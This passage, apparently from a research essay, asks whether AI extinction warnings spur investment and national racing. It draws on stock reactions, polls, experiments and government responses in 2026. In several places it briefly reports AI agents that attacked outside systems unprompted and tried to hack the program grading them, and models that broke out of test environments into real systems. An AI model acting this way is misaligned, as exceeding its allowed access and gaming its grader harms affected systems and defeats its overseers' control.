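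The standard way to measure such a reaction is an event study, which compares a share's movement with what it would probably have done without the news. The Nasdaq index fell 0.56% that day, so by a crude estimate, about 2.8 percentage points of Nvidia's fall came from something other than the general market. A proper study would also account for how strongly Nvidia usually moves with the market and for other events that day.

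Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, reported that Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose even as other companies fell. All three spend heavily on AI chips and data centres, and investors seemed to think they could profit by spending less. The pattern fits an expectation that companies would buy fewer chips. Nvidia should have risen if investors had taken the warnings as an advertisement for AI's power, and investors who feared extinction would have had no obvious reason to prefer Microsoft. Emmanuel Cau, a strategist at Barclays, told Yicai that people were asking whether capital spending would fall or grow more slowly for the sake of safety. Analysts at the broker Bernstein thought even that worry was excessive. In Caixin's *全球芯片、AI股齐跌* (2026), they argued that slowing down was not the same as pausing, and that demand for chips came more from running existing models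 than from training new ones.

Shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell by as much as 13.2% in Tokyo. But Ifeng's *AI狂潮突遇急刹，亚洲科技股集体下杀* (2026) reported that Altman had also said OpenAI would not go public that year, partly because of safety. SoftBank's shareholders may simply have been disappointed at having to wait for the listing.

In the days before Amodei's call, Coxon and Hubinger had talked about extinction but the heads of the companies had not yet backed a slowdown, so this period may be a cleaner test. Going by Yicai's figures, Nvidia's shares fell about 5% in the four trading days from 8 September, when Coxon resigned, to 11 September, whereas a successful sales pitch would have raised them. Still, investors may already have been expecting a slowdown or reacting to unrelated news, and a fall in Nvidia's shares is weak evidence of whether investors wanted shares in Anthropic.

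The 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause seems to have had little effect on markets. Gelong (2026) recalls in *5000亿美元的噪音* ("$500 billion of noise"), a Chinese market commentary, that markets hardly moved when the letter appeared. The commentary is an opinion piece urging investors not to panic, and it gives no figures for 2023. But if warnings reliably sold AI, a letter in which famous technologists said machines might replace humanity should have produced some enthusiasm.

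### Revenue as a rival explanation

Serazio notes that hundreds of billions of dollars flowed into AI after the 2023 letter. This shows that the letter did not frighten investors away, but not that it attracted them. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few months earlier, so investors could try the technology themselves, and they soon had sales figures as well.

Investors can react strongly to news about sales. On 27 August 2026, after Nvidia forecast that its revenue would grow by about 70% in its 2028 financial year, its market value rose by $441.5 billion in a day, according to Yicai. That was two and a half times what it lost on the Monday after Amodei's call. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz reports that estimates of the company's value on prediction markets fell by about 4% on this news, because investors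 were used to even faster growth.

Revenue cannot fully explain why people invest in AI companies, since investors also pay for profits they expect many years from now. They might expect more of those profits if they believe AI will soon improve itself, a claim they hear in extinction warnings but also in product launches and company forecasts. Someone who invests because Claude writes most of Anthropic's code would have the same reason to invest if nobody had mentioned extinction.

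### How to test the charge

No study appears to isolate the effect of extinction warnings on investment. A good one would separate news about danger from news about capability, because most warnings contain both. Researchers could randomly give professional investors one of four versions of the same company profile. The first would describe only the company's sales and products, the second would add evidence that its AI was about to become much more capable, the third would add an extinction warning to that evidence, and the fourth would include the warning without the evidence. If investors valued the company more highly after reading the second version than the first, but no more highly after the third than the second, the capability evidence would explain the increase. The fourth version would show whether the warning alone makes the product seem more powerful.

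Researchers could also run event studies on many past warnings, separating those that called for a slowdown from those that did not, and those by company insiders from those by academics. They could also compare fundraising by companies that talk about extinction with fundraising by companies that rarely do, matching companies with similar revenue and similarly capable models. One day's prices in September 2026 cannot replace these studies. The prices cast doubt on the idea that talk of danger reliably raises AI shares, but they cannot rule out a slower effect that builds over years.

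Extinction warnings might have the largest effect on investors in companies too young to have publicly traded shares. Such a company has no revenue and few products, so its investors depend on what people say the technology will become. DeepMind was in that position when Hassabis sought funding from Peter Thiel. A researcher looking for investors attracted by a warning would therefore learn more from the early funding of such companies than from Nvidia's share price.

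## What surveys and experiments show about the public

Most people who hear that AI could end humanity will never found an AI company or buy enough shares to influence one, but they vote, and a government needs some public support to race or slow down. Polls and experiments, nearly all American, suggest that most people are worried and would like AI to develop more slowly. If they all reacted like the friend in Karnofsky's story, they would instead want their own country to build AGI first. A minority wants AI to develop quickly, and the size of that minority depends a great deal on how pollsters ask about China.

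Concern about AI, support for regulation or a pause, and support for racing are separate attitudes. Supporting racing means wanting faster development so that one's own country wins. A person can worry about AI without wanting new laws, or want new laws and still not want to lose to China. Pollsters often ask about concern and regulation but less often about racing.

### Experiments on extinction warnings

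Critics of the 2023 extinction statement complained that it would distract people from the harm AI was already doing. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran the experiments between February and June 2024, recruiting participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. The first sample was 3,000 Americans, the second was 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third was 4,800 Americans. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

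Hoes and Gilardi showed each participant either five news headlines with their opening lines or no headlines. One group read only about AI as a catastrophic threat, another only about the harm it already causes, and a third only about its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing would be similar across groups.

In the first experiment, participants rated how capable AI was of causing existential harm, present-day harm and benefits. In the second, they rated how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be, and in the third, capability, likelihood and impact. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. The p-value is the probability of a result at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested.

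| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present-day harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present-day harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
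| AI's capability to cause present-day harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of present-day harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present-day harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present-day harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present-day harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The existential headlines made people slightly more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. The rise was 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 7% of the scale's range. The third experiment produced a similar rise on the same scale, but the result on the ten-point scale could easily be due to chance.

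Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that extinction warnings distract people from present-day harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present-day harm lower, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance at the 0.05 level and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants in the third experiment also thought AI less capable of causing a catastrophe than of causing present-day harm or bringing benefits, which is one argument for the proposal to warn about concrete harms instead of extinction.

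It is harder to tell whether the headlines also advertised AI. For the capability question, participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm, so a higher rating could mean that AI seemed more powerful, harder to control, or both. In the first experiment, reading about extinction also made people rate AI as more capable of present-day harm, which those headlines did not cover. Perhaps the warning made AI seem more powerful in general, but the effect was weaker in the third experiment and may have been due to chance. If warnings advertise AI, they should also raise people's opinion of its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi collected ratings of benefits but do not discuss whether the existential headlines changed them.

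Hoes and Gilardi's list of 19 outcomes does not include support for faster development or for one's own country winning. It includes willingness to sign a petition for responsible AI development and, in the second experiment, support for AI policies and a rating of how powerful AI seemed. The article's main text gives no results for these, but the data are online, so other researchers could check whether the existential headlines made AI seem more powerful without increasing support for regulation. People who reacted that way would resemble Karnofsky's friend.

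Wilson, an advocate of public outreach about AI risk, ran a pilot study in which 100 Americans each spent about three minutes reading one of four texts. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and family. Afterwards, 79% said they had become more concerned about catastrophic risks, and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. A story about gradually losing control had the largest average effect, but with 25 readers per text, the differences could be due to chance.

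Wilson's percentages are much weaker evidence than Hoes and Gilardi's results. Wilson had no comparison group that read nothing, and asked people to judge how much the text had changed their minds. People asked this may give the answer they think the researcher wants. Wilson also did not ask whether anyone now wanted AI to arrive sooner.

Researchers could test whether warnings encourage racing by randomly showing people an extinction warning, an article about China's progress in AI, both, or neither, and then asking everyone whether their country should speed up AI development. If the warning increased support for speed only among people who had also read about China, that would suggest it has this effect only when people have a rival in mind. The researchers should also ask the same people again some weeks later, because the effect of a single message often fades and neither Wilson nor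 Hoes and Gilardi report a follow-up.

### Opinion after the September 2026 warnings

By the autumn of 2026, Americans had heard extinction warnings many times, so polls from that time may give a better idea of how people respond outside an experiment. The polling company Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for *Politico* on 13–15 September, starting the day after Amodei called for a slowdown. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a moderate one. About half thought AI leaders who give such warnings believe them, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

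In the same poll, 48% said that AI was already "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted them to continue because of the benefits. The question mentioned benefits but not beating a rival, so those who wanted developers to continue did not necessarily want a race.

These totals also don't show how many people accepted the danger and still wanted development to continue. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk and 31% wanted to continue, possibly nobody held both views. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) gives the figures for Donald Trump's voters as 60% and 40%, so the two groups need not overlap there either. A better test of partial uptake would count how many of the people who feared extinction wanted development to continue.

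Support for regulation is broader than support for a pause. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A larger share, 86%, would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed this.

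Quinnipiac also gave people four options for the pace of development. Only 30% wanted companies to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it, so some of the 48% who chose a pause in the *Politico* poll might have preferred something milder.

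The latest of these polls most directly measures how fast people want AI to develop. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. Of these, 64% thought AI was developing too fast in the United States, 8% thought too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was about right. Among Democrats, 76% said "too fast", compared with 54% of Republicans.

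The September warnings may not have changed many minds about AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, had already found in February that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. The share of people who told Quinnipiac they expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53%, barely changed since March.

The share of people who think AI is moving too slowly does look higher, at 8% in AP-NORC's September poll compared with 2% in February and 1% in a YouGov poll that ended on 1 June. One would expect this sort of change if the warnings had persuaded some people that AI was worth having sooner. But the pollsters asked different questions. Pew reported 16% as "not sure", whereas AP-NORC's answers about pace add up to 99%, so some people who might have told Pew they were unsure may have told AP-NORC that AI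 was too slow.

### How a mention of China changes the answer

Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage. How many Americans seem to agree with him depends largely on whether pollsters make them choose between caution and speed.

Many Americans value U.S. leadership in AI when they don't have to give anything up for it. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, 43% said it was extremely or very important "for the U.S. to be the world's leader" in developing AI. Another 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that in AP-NORC's September poll, slightly fewer than half of adults put a high priority on competing with China, while about eight in ten put a high priority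 on keeping AI under human control. Respondents could rate both goals highly, so these answers do not show which one they would give up.

Support for speed falls when pollsters make people choose between speed and caution. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach that would manage potential risks to the country, while two in ten preferred rapid advancement "to stay ahead of countries like China". Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April 2026 that a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead.

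According to TIME, a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that advocates caution, offered voters the option of moving as fast as possible "to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI". Three-quarters of Democrats and three-quarters of Republicans instead preferred a "careful controlled approach". But the question defined that approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. A voter who feared China could therefore have chosen it without wanting America to give up its lead.

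An older poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, gives some evidence that thinking about China increases support for developing AI quickly. The pollsters asked people which AI policies they preferred, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader, and then repeated the question. The second time, 33% wanted policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, still a minority. The pollsters call this a 14% increase, presumably from 19%. The poll had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing about China, so some people may have changed their answers just because they were asked again.

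In the same poll, 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI. This resembles the case in the earlier model where a rival will probably build AGI anyway. People with so little trust might be expected to favour racing, unless they think AGI would be hard to control or care little about winning. Pollsters could learn more by asking separately what people would want if China agreed to slow down too and if it refused.

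The groups most worried about AI tend to care less about American leadership in it. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60, yet in Pew's survey only 26% of adults under 30 said American leadership was extremely or very important, compared with 56% of those aged 65 and over. Democrats worry more than Republicans about the speed of AI and care less about leading. This is some evidence against the theory that warnings make the public want a race, but it doesn't refute it, because age and party loyalty may shape people's attitudes to both AI and China.

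Some people want both to be cautious about AI and to win the race. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans and people who lean Republican put a high value on American leadership, and in AP-NORC's survey, 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. If both figures are accurate, at least a few Republicans must hold both views. They might support a slowdown only if it included China.

### What worried people do

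People who fear extinction from AI rarely treat it as an important political issue. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026. Of those voters, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Only about 2% of voters did both, while 25% thought extinction was likely but did not name AI.

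People sound much more determined when a pollster raises the subject. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports on a Fox News poll published the day before Jain's began, in which 77% of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Politicians who want to race may therefore lose few votes by ignoring a preference that most voters share. That could change if a party made AI a major issue. In AP-NORC's September poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, thinks either party could gain by convincing the public that it has the right approach.

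People who want AI to slow down also help to pay for it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults used chatbots in 2026, compared with 33% in 2024, when Pew asked a slightly different question. Of people with jobs, 38% used chatbots for work. Some of them may feel they have little choice if their colleagues or competitors use them, and one person quitting will not slow the industry. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who told the Associated Press he feared losing his job to self-driving trucks, said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

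The few people who can fund AI companies or work for them have much more influence than the rest of the public, but national polls reveal very little about them. If one adult in 10,000 had the skills or money to help start an AGI company, a poll of 2,000 adults would most likely include none of them. The United States would still have more than 20,000 such people, and a new company might need only a few hundred. A warning could therefore make nearly everyone more cautious and still speed up AI development if it led enough of these people to fund or join AI companies.

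## How governments responded to the extinction warnings of September 2026

Presidents and security ministers can do far more than voters to start or stop a race. In September 2026, people inside the leading AI companies issued a burst of extinction warnings, and several of these officials responded publicly within days. Every government heard the warnings at about the same time, so there is no group of unwarned officials to compare them with. Their responses do show what officials chose to repeat, deny or ignore when they heard about AI's dangers and its potential rewards together.

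### The warnings

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said he was leaving the AI industry. He was 27 and had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote on X that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on the people doing it, but did not accuse either company of faking it.

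Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. He told readers not to "underestimate the power of this technology", and predicted superhuman systems that would soon "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight" and acquire real power and resources. He meant this as a warning, but an official already worried about China could have taken his prediction as a reason to build such systems sooner.

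Senior colleagues backed him the same night. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors, added that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

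Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined them on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident at OpenAI that alarmed him. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of the code-sharing site Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the program grading them. The attack hurt no one and did little economic damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

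Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its own employees, and Anthropic promised to do this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with governments helping where laws hindered such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about alignment from the weaker models available then. He now believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

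In the essay, Amodei also made the case for building AI. He opened with his belief that it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and a president would have found little to disagree with in the opening paragraphs. He wrote that refusing to build AI would either deprive humanity of these benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. He also maintained that the United States could keep its lead under a coordinated slowdown.

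### Trump's answer

Donald Trump first responded on 10 September, two days before Amodei's essay. When a reporter asked whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction, he replied, "No, I don't have any." Constantin (2026), in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, reports that he worried instead that the United States would be in "a very bad position" if it failed to win. He put the US lead over China at about a year.

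Trump repeated the point at his golf course in Ireland, after the companies' heads had begun calling for restraint. "Whoever wins with AI, wins," he told reporters (Information Age, *Trump doubles down on AI amid calls for slowdown*, 2026). He conceded that "we could put guardrails", but said that "negative forces" were raising the subject and describing things that would not happen.

By Monday 14 September Trump was angrier. In a series of Truth Social posts, he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a hoax and compared it to the investigation into his 2016 campaign's ties with Russia. He wrote that the only guardrails America needed were a strong and smart president. Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that he attacked Amodei by name and asked why AI companies wanted regulation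 that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Some commentators were calling the warnings a sales pitch, but Trump thought they would ruin the companies that made them.

He also told his followers that the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI. Whether or not Xi put it that way, the belief matters because, in the earlier model, a listener who is certain that a rival will build AGI can disregard the size of the disaster.

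A week later Trump was still mocking the people who predicted an apocalypse. On 21 September he assured the public that robots would not attack humans any time soon (Raw Story, *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas*, 2026).

### The new name

Around the same time, Trump renamed AI. He argued at the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and the first won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. On 29 September he directed federal agencies by executive order to use "super intelligence", or SI, in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents.

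Trump's order that US agencies call AI "super intelligence" (SI) changed very little except the wording. SI now means whatever American law already defined as AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). Existing rules, contracts and grants keep the old term. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than the best humans, but the US federal government now uses it for all AI, including spam filters. This could cause confusion, because the people who most fear superintelligence want governments to ban it, and a federal official who uses the new definition will read "ban superintelligence" as a demand to ban all AI.

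The name "Super Intelligence" is weak evidence that Trump took the warnings as a sign of AI's power and ignored the danger. Coxon had used the term in a post that a very large audience read two weeks before the UN speech, but technology executives had used it for years to describe what they hoped to sell, and Trump said he changed the name because the old one sounded fake. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes Politico's reporters, who described the order as an attempt to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". If they are right, the warnings influenced the new name because they were frightening voters, not because they had impressed the president with AI's power.

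*America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the White House's website for its AI programmes, carries the headline "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." The stated reason is that whoever builds the largest "ecosystem" will set global standards and "reap the economic and security rewards". This goal is broader than the decisive strategic advantage that advocates of racing to AGI usually have in mind, because a country could have the largest AI industry in the world, and grow rich from it, without dominating other countries.

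### The accord of 29 September

On the day he signed the order, Trump also met the heads of the largest American AI companies at the White House and signed a safety agreement with them. The signatories included Amodei, Elon Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The companies promised four layers of controls on their most advanced models, including internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The agreement leaves room for Congress to legislate later.

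Trump called the Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Its independent audits resemble the first of Amodei's three steps. However, its monitoring, audits and board oversight govern how carefully a company builds AI but don't limit how fast it does so, so a president who wanted to win a race could sign all of it without giving anything up.

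Two weeks after using the word "hoax", however, Trump described the agreement as "almost like a constitution" and "a form of protection", in remarks that Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026) reprinted. People don't usually ask for protection from a danger they believe is a hoax, but he may have meant protection from hackers or terrorists who misuse AI, which would be consistent with everything he had said about extinction. He may also have wanted to reassure voters before the November midterm elections. That autumn he also remarked that superintelligence may be "too super", which sounds like the beginning of a worry about control, though such a brief remark is weak evidence.

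### Talks with China

The American government did more about the danger in talks with China than at home. Xi came to Washington in late September for a three-day summit, where the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces. The White House also announced that the two presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthrough, but that analysts valued the new working groups because they might stop a dispute from escalating.

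A channel for incidents is useful mainly if officials believe that an AI system might do something its owner did not intend. If a swarm of American agents attacked Chinese computers by mistake, Beijing might think it was an act of war, and a telephone call could prevent a catastrophe. So the agreement is some evidence that officials on both sides took the risk of accidents seriously, regardless of what Trump was telling his followers. But the agreement doesn't require either country to slow down.

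Trump and Xi disagreed openly about AI rules when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

Trump and Xi did reach an understanding about weapons. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, announced the next day that both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), another Reuters report, quotes his version of the rule: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Bessent insisted that this had nothing to do with competition. He said American companies still had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that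 people were using in cyberattacks.

The rule covers one fairly narrow way of losing control, in which a government hands a decision about war to a machine. It would not have prevented the incident at OpenAI, where agents attacked other computers during a test and no government had handed them a decision. The rule is also hard to verify, since an outsider who watches a missile launch can't tell whether a person approved it or how carefully that person reviewed it.

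Bessent also thought China was probably "many years behind" in making its own advanced chips. If so, America could use some of its lead to work on safety and still be ahead, which is roughly what Amodei had proposed. Bessent instead cited the lead to explain why America was succeeding in the competition. In the same week, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. These controls would help America win a race, but they might also make a race less urgent by lowering the chance that China gets to AGI first.

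### The Chinese side

In the autumn, Xi publicly asked for cooperation and human control, which was close to the response the warnings were meant to produce. He may have done so out of self-interest, since a country that is a year behind gains from any rule that slows the leading country, whether or not it fears extinction. Self-interest could also explain Trump's refusal, because the leading country has the most to lose from a limit on speed.

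Chinese officials also say different things about AI. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article warning that foreign powers could use AI to threaten social order in China. He also warned that the hacking abilities of two American products, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5-Cyber, could endanger the country's critical infrastructure. He called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition", according to a Reuters report carried by Geo News.

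China gives up little by appealing for cooperation. A sacrifice would be better evidence that its leaders fear losing control of AI. For example, a Chinese company might delay a model on the government's orders because nobody could show that it was safe.

### Four ways to hear a warning

A listener can believe or doubt that AGI is dangerous, and can believe or doubt that it is valuable, so there are four possible responses to a warning. There were clear examples of three of them in the autumn of 2026.

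In September, Trump rejected the danger but still saw AI as worth pursuing. Holden Karnofsky feared this reaction when he imagined a friend who grasps AI's power but not its danger. This view strongly favours racing in the earlier model, where racing is worth 65 to a listener who puts the chance of losing control at 10%, 130 if that chance is zero, and 180 if the rival is also certain to build. Trump's statements also match the worst part of Futerman's "valley of doom", where officials see their rival, not the AI, as the threat to their country's existence.

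Karnofsky's friend learned about AI's power from the person warning him, but Trump had already believed in the race for more than a year and didn't need Coxon to tell him that AI was powerful. So although the warnings failed to persuade him of the danger, they didn't necessarily make him think the race was more worth winning.

Bessent and Chen accepted that AGI was both dangerous and worth winning, but Bessent spoke most vividly about dangerous Chinese models, and Chen about dangerous American ones. OpenAI's founders had likewise written to one another about the harm that Google's AGI would do. As in the model, officials can take the danger seriously and still speed up if they think their rival's AGI is more dangerous than their own. The agreements on incidents and on military decisions are the best evidence that some officials also worried about their own systems.

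Senator Bernie Sanders responded only to the danger. He praised the companies for wanting to slow down but thought slowing down wasn't enough. He said someone racing towards a cliff does not just "ease up on the gas pedal". He urged Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty that would pause AI and ban superintelligence. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called on countries and companies to act urgently against "unprecedented risks", and the European Commission asked for global rules.

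None of these people could win the race. Sanders is one senator, Türk runs no AI laboratory, and the leading companies are American and Chinese. That pattern fits the theory that a warning mainly tempts those who could win. It also fits the more ordinary explanation that human rights officials talk about rights and presidents talk about winning, whatever the subject. Hearing what Türk's former colleagues say after they join a government that is building AGI would help distinguish the two explanations.

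Some commentators thought that, to impress investors, the companies were exaggerating both how dangerous and how powerful the technology was. A government that agreed would probably ignore the warnings. This would look the same as not having heard them, so some governments may well have responded this way without anybody noticing.

### What security officials believe

Karnofsky expected national-security officials in particular to conclude that if AI is dangerous, their own side must build it first. Chen runs an intelligence service, so his article is rare direct evidence of how such officials think, but it supports only half of that prediction. He called AI both a danger and a battleground, and he may well want China to win. But the passages that Reuters reported do not present the danger as his reason for wanting to win, and a security minister could have written them even if nobody had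 ever mentioned extinction.

Public statements are a poor guide to what officials think. Trump was speaking to voters shortly before an election, when most Americans feared AI and opposed the data centres that much of his economic policy depended on. If he had privately decided that superintelligence was dangerous and that America had to have it first, he would have had good reason to call the danger a hoax, because frightened voters might have stopped him from building it. An official who wanted to race because of the warnings might therefore sound the same as one who didn't believe them. Shane Legg of DeepMind considered this possibility in 2011, when he predicted that governments might "secretly panic".

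Interviews with officials who recently left office would help because they can speak more freely, though they may want to look wiser than they were. Anonymous surveys would reach more people. A war game could get closer to the decision itself. In one version, 20 teams of serving officials would each play an American government whose leading AI company is months away from superintelligence. All the teams would read the same report on what the system can do, and half would also read that an earlier version escaped during a test. If the teams that read about the escape spent less on speeding up development and called Beijing more often than the others, warnings about control would seem to work on the people who matter most. If they spent more, the result would support Karnofsky's view. However, 20 teams is a small sample, and players take risks in a game that they might not take with their own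 country.

### Timing and cause

Most of the American response had begun before the warnings. Trump renamed AI three weeks after Coxon resigned, and the timing alone could suggest that the resignation led to the renaming.

Trump spoke at a summit called "Winning the AI Race" in July 2025, fourteen months before Coxon's post. That month he signed orders to speed up permits for data centres and to promote exports of American AI. In November 2025 he launched the Genesis Mission, in which 15 federal agencies work with industry and the national laboratories to use AI in science. The government's website now lists all three as super intelligence initiatives. The Truthdig critique *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that the administration treats technological primacy as a matter of national security, which allows it to oppose a slowdown as strategically dangerous. Someone who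 holds that view will hear a call to slow down as a threat, however it is worded.

The cautious part of the response had also begun earlier. On 4 September, four days before Coxon resigned, Reuters reported that the United States and China were preparing a dialogue on AI safety for the middle of the month. The likely topics included cooperation on monitoring cyberattacks by AI and sharing information between American and Chinese laboratories. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Those announcements explain the planned dialogue better than the extinction warnings do, because its likely topics were closer to incidents of that kind.

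The incidents are also a small test of Tan's prediction that a serious AI accident would not slow a race unless it changed the incentives. By late November the companies' heads had asked for a slower pace, and Amodei had followed his September essay with proposals for legislation. The two governments had agreed to talk to each other when something goes wrong, but neither had agreed to limit the pace of development, and no company faced a penalty for breaking the White House accord. This fits the prediction so far, but the accident at OpenAI did very little damage, and a government might react differently to one that killed people.

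The American government's wish to race predates the warnings of September 2026, though earlier warnings may have contributed to it. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made it the first recommendation of that year's report that Congress fund a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The leaders of the main AI companies had signed the extinction statement eighteen months before, and Leopold Aschenbrenner had published his case for beating China to superintelligence that June. The commissioners may have taken their idea of AGI's power from people who feared it, from people who were selling it, or from reports of what China was doing. Their correspondence and early drafts might show which.

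## Warnings about misuse and warnings about loss of control advertise different abilities

In September 2026 Donald Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, urged the operators of sensitive government systems to replace their encryption sooner. It did so after private warnings from AI companies, as Sabin reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (2026). Trump was dismissing the danger of an AI that nobody controls, while the NSA was worried that people might use what AI had discovered.

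People who warn about misuse claim that someone could direct an AI system to do harm, which assumes that control works at least well enough for the attacker's purpose. People who warn about loss of control also claim that the system would be powerful, but they deny that anyone could reliably direct it. To see a reason to build AGI, a listener needs to believe that it would be both powerful and controllable, and only the misuse warning supports both beliefs.

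Warnings about misuse usually imply a much less powerful system than warnings about loss of control do. Someone who fears that a chatbot will help a novice make a virus is describing one harmful skill, and need not think the chatbot could overpower a government. Most people who warn about misuse also fear that too many people will have the system, which contradicts the premise for racing that one controller could keep it from everyone else.

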